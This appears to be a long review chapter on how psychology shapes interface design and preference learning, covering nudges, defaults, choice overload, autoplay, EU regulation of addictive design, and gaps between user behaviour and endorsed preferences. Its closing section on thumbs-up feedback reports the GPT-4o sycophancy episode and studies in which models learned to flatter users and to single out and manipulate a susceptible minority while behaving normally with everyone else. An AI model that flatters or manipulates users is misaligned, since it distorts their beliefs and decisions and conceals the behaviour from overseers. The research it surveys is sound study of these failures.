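A second experiment could test whether people who differ in loss aversion prefer different models. Researchers could offer each participant a choice between an assistant whose answers are always of the usual quality and one whose answers are better or worse with equal probability. The improvement a participant demands before choosing the second assistant would measure her loss aversion for text, much as the coin toss does for money. The researchers could then train one model with weights matched to the most loss-averse participants and another with weights matched to the least, and let both groups try both models without knowing which is which. Measuring users' loss aversion is worthwhile if each group prefers the model that matches it. If both groups prefer the same model, developers can go on choosing the weights by trial and error.

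## Nudges, willpower and choice overload in interface design

Psychology influenced how KTO learns from ratings. Designers also use psychology earlier, to decide what people see before they choose or rate anything. They have borrowed the ideas that small changes in presentation steer choices, that willpower runs out with use, and that too many options put people off. An interface built on these ideas changes what people do, and a preference-learning system then treats that behavior as evidence of what they want.

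### Nudges

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued in *Nudge* (2008) that organisations can improve people's choices by presenting the options differently, without banning anything or changing prices much. In a typical experiment from the same year, Noah Goldstein, Robert Cialdini and Vladas Griskevicius put different signs in hotel bathrooms. About 44% of guests reused their towels when the sign said that most guests did, compared with 35% when it only asked them to help the environment. Interface designers concluded that a few well-chosen words or a better-placed button can change behaviour cheaply, which is one reason websites have "most popular" badges and progress bars.

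Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled 447 effects of nudges from 212 publications and found an average d of 0.43. If that were right, the average person who got a nudge would show more of the desired behaviour than about 67% of people who didn't. Mertens and colleagues found moderate publication bias, but Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought it was severe. They reanalysed the data using a set of models with different assumptions about which results get published, and the average fell to 0.04. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reviews the dispute and also gives another team's corrected average of −0.01.

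Corrections like these depend on statistical assumptions about unpublished studies. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided much of this problem by collecting every trial run by two large American nudge units. These units test nudges for governments, for instance by rewording a letter about a benefit. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, an 8% increase. In a comparison sample of trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points, a 33% increase.

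Publication bias can produce a gap like this even if every researcher is honest. Imagine a nudge that really raises sign-ups from 20% to 21.4%. Many teams test it, some with 500 people in each group and some with 10,000, roughly the median sizes in the academic and government samples.

| | 500 per group | 10,000 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest increase that is statistically significant | 5.0 points | 1.1 points |
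| Chance of a significant increase | 8% | 69% |
| Average of the significant increases | 6.2 points | 1.7 points |

If journals print only the significant increases, readers of the small trials will think the nudge is more than four times as strong as it is. These small trials reach significance only when chance adds several points to the effect. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap between the two sets of trials. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges.

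The government results are good evidence that some nudges work a little. A 1.4-point gain may be worth having if it costs nothing and reaches a million people. But a designer who expects a new reminder to change behaviour by a third will probably be disappointed. Even the modest average may not hold for nudges with a different purpose. After correcting for publication bias, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached the conclusion in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

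### Why defaults are different

Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists, objected to averaging all nudges together. Its post *Meaningless Means* argues that 0.43 describes no particular nudge, because the pooled studies have so little in common. If five studies of defaults each find an effect of 0.7 and five studies of reminders find none, the average is 0.35, which is wrong for both. The same objection applies to a corrected average of 0.04. Maier and colleagues accepted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that this variation is important. Their original letter, quoted in PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging*, had already said that results varied within almost every category, so particular nudges could still work even if the average nudge does not.

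Defaults, which are what people get if they do nothing, are the best candidates. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults in 2019 and found an average effect of d = 0.68, although it varied a lot and some studies found no effect. They discuss three reasons people stay with a default: switching takes effort, the default can look like a recommendation, and people may come to regard it as something they already have. A default can work through one or more of these.

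Strong evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported in 2001 that 86% of new employees at an American company took part in its pension plan after it began enrolling them automatically, compared with 49% of those hired the year before, who had to sign up. The effect on long-run saving appears much smaller. James Choi and colleagues examined nine pension plans in 2024 and estimated that automatic enrolment raises saving by only about 0.6% of income, after accounting for employees who change jobs and withdraw their savings.

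Defaults are a problem for a system that learns from choices because they strongly affect what people choose. If the two groups of employees were otherwise alike, the form alone determined whether 37% of them were in the plan. Similarly, a video service that records "kept autoplay on" learns very little about whether the viewer likes autoplay. It would learn more from viewers who changed their settings, but they are a small and unusual group.

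### Willpower

Ego depletion is the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply, so that using it on one task leaves less for the next. In the best-known experiment, which Roy Baumeister and colleagues published in 1998, hungry students sat in front of fresh chocolate cookies and a bowl of radishes. Some could eat only the radishes. Afterwards, all the students tried to solve an unsolvable puzzle. Those who had resisted the cookies gave up after about 8 minutes, while those who had eaten them kept going for about 19. A 2010 meta-analysis of almost 200 tests found an average effect size of 0.62.

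Two large collaborations then failed to find this depletion effect. The first, in 2016, had 2,141 people at 23 laboratories do a tiring or an easy version of a task of spotting the letter "e", and then tested their self-control on another task. The effect was 0.04 and not significant. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs replied that the first task did not require people to overcome a strong habit, so it may not have used up any willpower. Vohs then led a second project, using procedures that its planners had chosen as good tests of the theory. Its results, published in 2021, showed an effect of 0.06 across 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, again not significant. A rested person picked at random would outperform a depleted one about 67% of the time if the effect were 0.62, but only about 52% of the time if it were 0.06.

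The theory still has defenders. Another 2021 project, by Junhua Dang and colleagues, used a different pair of tasks in 12 laboratories and found a significant effect of 0.10. Baumeister and colleagues argued in 2024 that people conserve willpower when it runs low rather than running out of it, and that this is easier to detect with longer, more demanding tasks. The revised theory may be right, but it is harder to test, because a person who performs normally may have chosen to use the willpower she had left. On the evidence so far, designers have no reason to expect a noticeable loss of self-control after a few minutes of choosing between videos.

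Designers can justify break reminders and time limits without ego depletion. A reminder can help someone who has lost track of time, and a limit can help someone who expects to be tempted. The participants in *Digital Addiction* cut their use when they could set limits, regardless of why they had overused their phones. A bedtime limit is even simpler to justify because people need sleep.

Other design rules do need the theory of willpower depletion, such as tightening a limit based on how many decisions the user has made that day, or giving less weight to taps late in a session on the assumption that the user's willpower is low by then. Without that theory, a late tap might still be a poor guide to what the user wants, but the designer would have to show that. The user could also be tapping less carefully because the best items came first.

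### Choice overload and short lists

The evidence for choice overload began with a study that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000, in which a Californian grocery displayed either 6 or 24 jams for tasting. More passers-by stopped at the large display (60%) than at the small one (40%), but only 3% of those who stopped at the large display bought jam, compared with 30% at the small one. Of everyone who walked past, about 12% bought jam when the display was small and under 2% when it was large. The lesson for designers seemed to be to offer fewer options.

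In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with about 5,000 participants. The average effect of a larger assortment was almost exactly zero. In some experiments more options made people less likely to choose or less satisfied, and in others the opposite happened. Five years later, Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman tried to explain the differences with a meta-analysis of 99 results. They found that larger assortments cause more trouble when:

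- the options are hard to compare, or none is clearly best;
- the task is hard, for example because time is short;
- people don't know what they like;
- people want to make a definite choice, not just look around.

These conditions are plausible, but Chernev and colleagues identified them by comparing experiments that also differed in other ways, so the conditions are more useful for deciding where to run a test than for predicting its result. A film service might first test a shorter list on new members on weekday evenings, and keep showing the full catalogue to film buffs who are browsing.

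Dirk Bollen and colleagues tested choice overload in film recommendations in 2010. After 174 people had rated some films, a recommender gave each person one of three lists: the 5 best matches, the 20 best matches, or the 5 best plus 15 weaker ones. People found the list of 20 good films more attractive than the list of 5, but harder to choose from. These effects cancelled out, so people were about equally satisfied with the film they picked. The study did not measure their satisfaction after watching the film, which may differ.

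A short list can therefore be justified, but not by a general rule that more choice is harmful. If people are as happy with 5 films as with 20, a short list saves them time and fits on a phone. That argument works only if the recommender can put something suitable in the top 5. The system also learns less from a short list, because a viewer cannot show a taste for documentaries if the list never includes one.

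### Autoplay, endless feeds and break prompts

In an experiment published in 2025, Brennan Schaffner and colleagues tested the effect of turning off autoplay for 76 American Netflix users. It shortened the average session and reduced daily viewing. The participants were split on whether autoplay's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, so not everyone saw watching less as an improvement.

Changing feeds that never end involves similar trade-offs. Nicolas Ruiz, Gabriela Molina León and Hendrik Heuer (2024) compared an infinite scroll with a feed in which people had to react to each post before they could see the next. The 30 participants remembered posts better when they had to react, but most found it frustrating. Ulrik Lyngs and colleagues (2020) tested two changes to Facebook with 58 students. Removing the news feed and reminding students what they had come to do both helped them stay on task.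 However, the reminders annoyed many of them, and some students without a feed worried about missing something. All these samples are small, and the participants knew they were in a study.

A larger effect came from one sec, an app that people install to interrupt their own use of other apps. When a user opens Instagram, for example, one sec makes her wait briefly and then asks whether she wants to continue. David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen (2023) analysed data from 280 users over six weeks. The users turned back 36% of the time, and by the sixth week they tried to open the apps 37% less often than in the first. They had chosen to install one sec, so the result may not apply to people who haven't. In a second experiment, with 500 people, the researchers tested the parts of the design separately. The offer to turn back had the largest effect and the delay also helped,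 but a message encouraging people to deliberate had no clear effect. That is surprising if a pause works by engaging System 2, since the message was the part aimed most directly at deliberation.

Prompts that are easy to dismiss seem to do much less. When TikTok tested a prompt for teenagers after 60 minutes of use, their daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, according to internal documents that became public through an American lawsuit in 2024. Both groups were interrupted, but the one sec users had asked for the interruption and saw it before the session began. Either difference, or the designs of the two studies, could explain why the effect was larger among one sec users.

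### The European Commission's cases

Regulators have started to describe these features in psychological terms. In February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "addictive design" breaks the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, citing its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. The announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), says TikTok constantly "rewards" users with new content, which fuels the urge to keep scrolling and shifts their brains into "autopilot mode". It adds that scientific research links this to compulsive behaviour and reduced self-control. In July, the Commission repeated the "autopilot" wording in a parallel preliminary finding against Meta, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*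 (2026).

"Autopilot mode" isn't a technical term with an agreed test. It could refer to habit, to System 1, to absorption in a task or to a loss of self-control, and the evidence for each is different. The press releases do not name the studies behind the term. *Just One More Video…* (Lievens, Shala and Verdoodt, Verfassungsblog, 2026) analysed the TikTok case in March, when the Commission had not yet published the full findings.

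Much of the legal case doesn't depend on the phrase. As Lievens and colleagues explain, Article 34 of the Act requires very large platforms to assess "systemic risks" every year, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The Commission says TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. If TikTok had those figures and left them out, its assessment may have been inadequate whatever goes on in users' brains. The Commission also says TikTok's time-management tools are too easy to dismiss to be effective, and a measured fall of a minute and a half a day would support that without any psychology.

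The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, and make its recommender less focused on engagement. To show that these remedies are proportionate, the Commission should have evidence that the features cause harmful use. Experiments like the one on Netflix can show that autoplay makes people watch more, but people also watch more when the programmes are good. A theory of self-control could help distinguish compulsive use from use that people enjoy, as could evidence of lost sleep, failed attempts to cut down, or regret.

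The Commission's preliminary finding of 6 November 2026 against TikTok relies on a different mechanism. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, which can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. To support this "rabbit hole" argument, the Commission needs evidence that the feed repeats such content and that repeated exposure hurts some users. It doesn't need to make a claim about willpower, because a user could choose every video deliberately and still be worse off.

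TikTok rejects all of this. Dittmer, in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026), reports that a TikTok representative responded to the November finding by saying that the Commission's statements "distort our platform's architecture". Some sympathetic lawyers also have doubts about the legal case, though not about the psychology. Julian Morgan, in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), regards compulsive design as a real and serious harm, but points out that the Act neither defines addictive design nor mentions autoplay or infinite scroll. Courts might therefore decide that the platforms could not have known what the law required. Morgan also notes that in an earlier case against X, the final decision came about seventeen months after the preliminary findings. On that timetable, decisions on TikTok and Meta would come in 2027 or later.

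New legislation could fill the gap. In autumn 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, on children's safety online, and the Digital Fairness Act, on consumer protection. Neither is law yet. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, observe that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. One article of the Digital Fairness Act would ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or "materially distort" their economic behaviour, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A regulator could apply the ban on distortion by measuring how an interface changes people's choices, without a theory of why it changes them. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the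 proposal also makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". The rules on unfair influence could then cover a user's choice to stay for another video, even though no money changes hands.

The Digital Fairness Act would also let users turn off addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much for users to do. Research on defaults supports her objection. If autoplay is on by default, many people who would be content without it will never turn it off. But this doesn't prove that autoplay should be off by default, since many people who would enjoy it would then never turn it on.

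### Whether testing makes the theory dispensable

A large platform doesn't seem to need any of these theories to answer a question such as "Does this prompt reduce viewing?" It can test a change directly, for example by turning autoplay off for a random million users and comparing them with another million. The result would be far more relevant to the platform than an experiment with radishes, and it would be just as valid if every theory of self-control were false. A company that keeps a complete record of its tests also avoids publication bias, as the nudge units did.

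However, companies usually run such tests for a few weeks and judge them by engagement. Engagement can mislead because, as the two-self model of Kleinberg and colleagues shows, sessions get longer both when content improves and when it becomes harder to stop. Short tests can also get the direction of an effect wrong. In 2022, Facebook's data scientists described what happened when they sent some users far fewer notifications. Those users visited less at first, so a short test would have counted against the change, but after about a year they were visiting more than before. Tests on one app also miss what people do elsewhere. A teenager who is nudged off TikTok at eleven o'clock may spend the next hour on YouTube. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) examines substitution as one reason why nudges achieve less at scale than in trials.

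Longer tests with better measures would address most of these complaints. A platform could vary autoplay for six months, track sleep and total screen time in a group of volunteers, and ask users afterwards whether they want the feature back. Ego depletion and choice overload would contribute little beyond ideas for what to test. The designers would still have to decide how to weigh an extra half-hour of sleep against a programme that somebody enjoyed.

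Theory is more useful when a designer cannot test everything. If autoplay works because stopping takes effort, then an endless feed of comments should have a similar effect, and a large "stop" button should weaken both. If it works because viewers take it as a recommendation, a label saying that the next video is not a recommendation might be enough to weaken the effect. The designer can use each explanation to predict how an untried feature will work, and testing that prediction would take less work than testing every feature separately.

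A platform could avoid setting a default for autoplay by asking each new user whether the next episode should start automatically, with neither answer preselected. It could ask again after a month, once the user has experience with the setting. The platform would learn more about what the user wants from those two answers than from a year of episodes that started automatically.

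## Measured gaps between what people do and what they endorse

After people read a post, watch a video or use a chatbot, a platform can ask what they thought of it and compare their answers with what they did. An endorsed preference is what a person says they want on reflection. If people often click on things they say they don't want to see, clicks are a poor measure of endorsed preferences, whether the cause is impulse, habit or a misleading headline. A designer can therefore measure the gap between behavior and endorsed preferences without a theory of the mind. Researchers have usually found a gap, but its size depends heavily on the content and on the question asked.

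### Twitter's feed and its users' answers

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes a February 2023 study that asked 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

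On that question, the engagement feed did slightly better than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations, but its political tweets did worse, by 0.18. Those tweets also expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations) and left readers angrier (0.37).

The two feeds differ far more in how much people use them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that a group of users Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users. The figures come from different samples, but together they suggest that people read much more on a feed whose tweets they barely preferred.

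The result shows that a company can't infer from longer visits that people want more of everything that keeps them there, least of all angry political tweets. It doesn't show that engagement ranking is worse than no ranking, since users slightly preferred the tweets it selected overall.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a third feed, using the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from their pool of about 20. It contained less anger and less hostility between political groups than the engagement feed. But most of the reduction came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. In an earlier study of Facebook, Amanda Agan and colleagues had found that ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. People may endorse political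 loyalty on reflection, in which case asking them what they want to see will not remove it.

This third feed was an exploratory analysis, and nobody used it. The researchers could choose only from tweets that one of the other two feeds had selected. A platform with millions of posts to choose from might find civil tweets from opponents that people would welcome. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, the simulated feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

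The chronological feed isn't a neutral standard either, because people often follow accounts that an algorithm first showed them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that X's algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching the algorithm off.

### Recommendations for the ideal self

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built recommenders for actual and ideal preferences. They asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to train software that predicts both preferences from a person's reactions to other articles. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles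 and were then recommended one of the remaining ten. Some got the article the software predicted they would most "actually" want to read, some got the one it predicted they would most "ideally" want to read, and some got a random article.

The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the first two methods would have picked different articles. Ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Pick for actual preferences | Pick for ideal preferences |
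|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who got the ideal pick were also willing to pay about 19% more for the service. The gap is clear, and the experiment was large and preregistered, but the table doesn't show which article people wanted, because enjoyment is also a reason to read something. Both methods beat the random article on every measure, so people still felt better off with recommendations based on actual preferences than with random ones.

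The "actual" preferences were also answers to a question, so the experiment compares two kinds of stated preference more than it compares what people say with what they click on. Asking what people would "ideally" prefer can lead them to describe the reader they would like to be. The ideal recommender favoured personal finance tips over a paternity scandal. Someone may say that finance tips left her better off because they are meant to. Asking her a month later whether she had used any of them would give better evidence of whether they helped.

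Everyone in the experiment had to read the recommended article, even those who had declined it. On a real platform, the 60% who turned down the ideal pick would have done something else. Anwar and colleagues tried to solve this problem with their model of enrichment and temptation.

Identifying which individuals have a gap is harder than finding an average gap across a group. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They also divided a budget of coins among categories of news. The researchers recorded a gap if someone engaged with low-quality news after giving that category one coin or none. With so few posts and so little time, a single tap out of curiosity could be recorded as a gap.

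### Paying people to leave

Another way to check whether using a platform benefits people is to pay some of them to stop. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Compared with a control group, they spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarized. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations.

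They also used Facebook much less after the experiment and would accept less money to give it up again, although Facebook had not changed. Some may have lost a habit, while others may have found that they missed Facebook less than they had expected. Economists often value a free service by the payment people would demand to go without it, but in either case, the payment these users first demanded was a doubtful guide to what Facebook was worth to them.

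A much larger experiment followed before the 2020 presidential election. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay away for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay away for one week. They then asked how often participants had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

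Six weeks without Facebook improved this measure by 0.060 standard deviations compared with one week. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041, which was no longer significant after the planned correction for testing many outcomes. In one large review, psychological treatments improved people's emotional state by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. The researchers also tracked phone use. Most of the time freed from Facebook, and all the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps, so the experiment mainly compares these two platforms with other apps.

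These average benefits are small, and they apply only to people who were willing to leave for $25 a week. They fit the view that people use Facebook somewhat more than is good for their mood, but not the view that most of their use is worthless to them. Mood is also only part of what people want, since someone might accept a little more anxiety before an election to know what is going on.

Changing the feed seems to affect well-being even less than leaving the platform. Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 X users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Turning the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, but neither turning it on nor turning it off had a significant effect on well-being.

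### What platforms have learned from surveys

Companies can run larger and longer tests than academics, but they publish few of the results. Cunningham and colleagues held a workshop with 18 people, including staff from seven platforms, and added whatever public or leaked evidence they could find. Many of their conclusions rest on what anonymous participants said about their own companies.

The best evidence for engagement ranking is that people keep coming back. Several platforms have kept some users on mostly chronological feeds for months or years, and those users visit less often and spend less time. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes an experiment in which chronological feeds cut time spent on Facebook by about 20% and on Instagram by about 10% over three months. The chronological feeds also showed people more material from untrustworthy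 sources. A defender of engagement ranking can reasonably say that people who were free to leave chose to stay, and that a simpler feed would have served them worse.

But companies have increased retention further by giving up some engagement. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality filters, mainly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts. These users were more active than others after a month, but less active after two years. A short test would have been misleading in both cases, as with Facebook's cut in notifications.

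These quality scores are one kind of non-engagement signal, meaning any information about an item other than whether people will react to it. People who have worked at or studied large platforms write in Lawfare that companies already use many such signals. According to Social Media Today, Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, has justified using them by comparing some highly engaging content to a car crash that people can't look away from.

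Another signal comes from surveys about single items, such as "Is this post worth your time?" Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used them. Since only a few people see a survey, software predicts how everyone else would have answered, and the ranking formula can include the prediction. Suppose post A has an engagement score of 0.30 and a 40% chance that the reader would call it worth her time, while post B has 0.25 and 70%. If the survey prediction has a weight of 0.2, A scores 0.38 and B scores 0.39, so B ranks first. With a weight of 0.1, A ranks first, so someone has to decide how much considered answers should count relative to clicks.

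Predictions of people's answers are poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation in the real ones. They can still be useful because small improvements add up over many posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

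Answers also change with the wording. People give different answers when asked whether a post angers them and whether it would anger others. On five-point scales they rarely choose anything below 4, so YouTube tried options from "not good" through "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can exploit this sensitivity by trying different questions until it finds an innocuous one whose answers justify a demotion it already wanted to make. Former employees say that Facebook chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

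Platforms have had little success in raising people's overall satisfaction. In 2018, Facebook made a large change to its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions". The change increased the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found that it made no difference to general well-being. If engagement ranking were badly frustrating most users, one might expect a big change in ranking to produce a big change in satisfaction. But the alternatives in these tests still ranked mostly by engagement, and one product may have little influence on how satisfied people are with their lives.

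Few people use the controls that would let them say what they want. On most platforms, at most a few percent of users do more than follow accounts. The rest may be content with their feeds, or they may doubt that the controls work. That doubt is sometimes justified. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes a Facebook user with health anxiety who repeatedly asked for less distressing medical content and continued to get it.

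### Feeds re-ranked for other goals

Browser extensions and open platforms now let outsiders test their own rankings on real users. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such experiment. For up to six months around the 2024 American election, 9,386 people saw either their normal Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on their computers or versions altered by one of five algorithms. Some algorithms moved up compassionate or well-reasoned posts, one added news from credible sources, and another showed posts that challenged political stereotypes.

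Averaged over all five, time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. Political hostility fell slightly. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, and their well-being did not change. So X's own ranking was not the best available for keeping these people on X, and people did not report liking a feed more when it held them longer.

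The results also show the risk of replacing engagement with a designer's own idea of a good feed. The added news and the challenges to stereotypes caused most of the decline in reported experience. They displaced posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow, and bad news can be unpleasant even when it is accurate. By contrast, the algorithm that promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage reduced hostility without a significant decline in reported experience.

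Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a more encouraging experiment on Bluesky, in which William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election. The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. The third feed reduced the influence of toxic posts and of people who post constantly. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. Posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly between the engagement feed and the others, so a company that tracked only those actions would have missed the difference in enjoyment. However, Bluesky's users lean left and may have had particular reasons to dislike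 angry politics after that election.

Other researchers have asked users to set the goals themselves. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds built from an interview about what each person wanted to see. Participants approved of 56% of the posts, compared with 50% in a baseline feed. When people filled in a structured form instead, the feed was not reliably better than the baseline. Some of the gap may come from how hard it is to describe one's tastes. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) raises the same difficulty, arguing that people know they prefer nachos, for example, but often don't know how they came to prefer them.

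In *Compass* (2026), people could state and refine their wishes while they scrolled. Content they had asked to see more of made up 49% of their feeds and 59% of their watch time, compared with 20% and 21% for people without the tool. Compass users spent more of their watch time on this content than its share of their feeds would predict, which suggests that they meant their requests. But they also knew that researchers were studying whether they got what they asked for. They rated their time as better spent than the other group did, though the difference was not significant.

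### Thumbs-up and flattery

Users of AI assistants also give direct feedback, usually by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. This looks closer to an endorsed preference than a click on a post does, because the user is judging the answer. But users make this judgement straight away, before they have acted on the advice or found out whether it was true.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them and agreed with whatever they said. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch,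 the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the test results it did have were good.

Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Controlled studies make it plausible that the ratings contributed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that both human raters and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred well-written answers that agreed with the user over correct ones. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users rewarded manipulation,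 the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else, a pattern that an average rating would hide.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. A sycophantic assistant made people surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that replaced ratings with return visits, as *System-2 Recommenders* proposes for feeds, would probably still have favoured the sycophantic assistant.

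Participants endorsed the flattery, so this experiment did not find a gap between what they did and what they endorsed. The gap is between their judgement at the time and the one they might make after hearing the other side of the quarrel. The researchers did not check later whether anyone regretted the advice, and some participants may have been right not to apologise.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, provides some evidence about regret. They used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Users rated conversations with this potential more highly than others. But ratings fell below the usual level where there were signs that someone had acted on the assistant's value judgements, or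 had sent a message it drafted and then regretted it. People who had apparently acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations highly, perhaps because they still held those beliefs. A later survey would therefore identify the first group but not the second.

Some people still want a warm and agreeable assistant after thinking about it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users asked for the old model back, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Some users said openly that they had grown attached to its manner. Their behaviour matched their stated preference, so a designer who overrules them needs another reason, such as evidence that the assistant harms them.

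### What could cause the gap

The experiments compare behaviour with judgements, so they can show that the two differ but not why. The cause matters when a designer chooses a remedy. The following table lists a test for each of five possible causes.

| Possible cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Impulse | People who choose tomorrow's articles today pick more of what they endorse |
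| Habit | The gap stays smaller after a few weeks' break |
| Social pressure | People would gladly leave if their friends left too |
| Poor information | The gap shrinks when headlines and previews are more accurate |
| Answers meant to impress | People ask for different things when their answers change their own feeds |

Habit could explain both the results of *Digital Addiction* and the persistent fall in Facebook use after the 2018 experiment, but the fall could also have happened because people learned that life without Facebook was better than they had thought. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence of social pressure. American college students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed on it, but would have paid an average of $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave.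 A student with these preferences could wish TikTok didn't exist and still choose, after careful thought, to open it every day, so a pause before the app opens wouldn't help her.

Curiosity may explain part of the appeal of hostile posts. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) describes a study in which researchers used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments for six weeks, and people spent less time on the platforms. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic content makes people curious. Someone who opens an angry thread to find out what the argument is about hasn't necessarily lost self-control. A short summary of the argument might satisfy her better than reading the thread or having it hidden.

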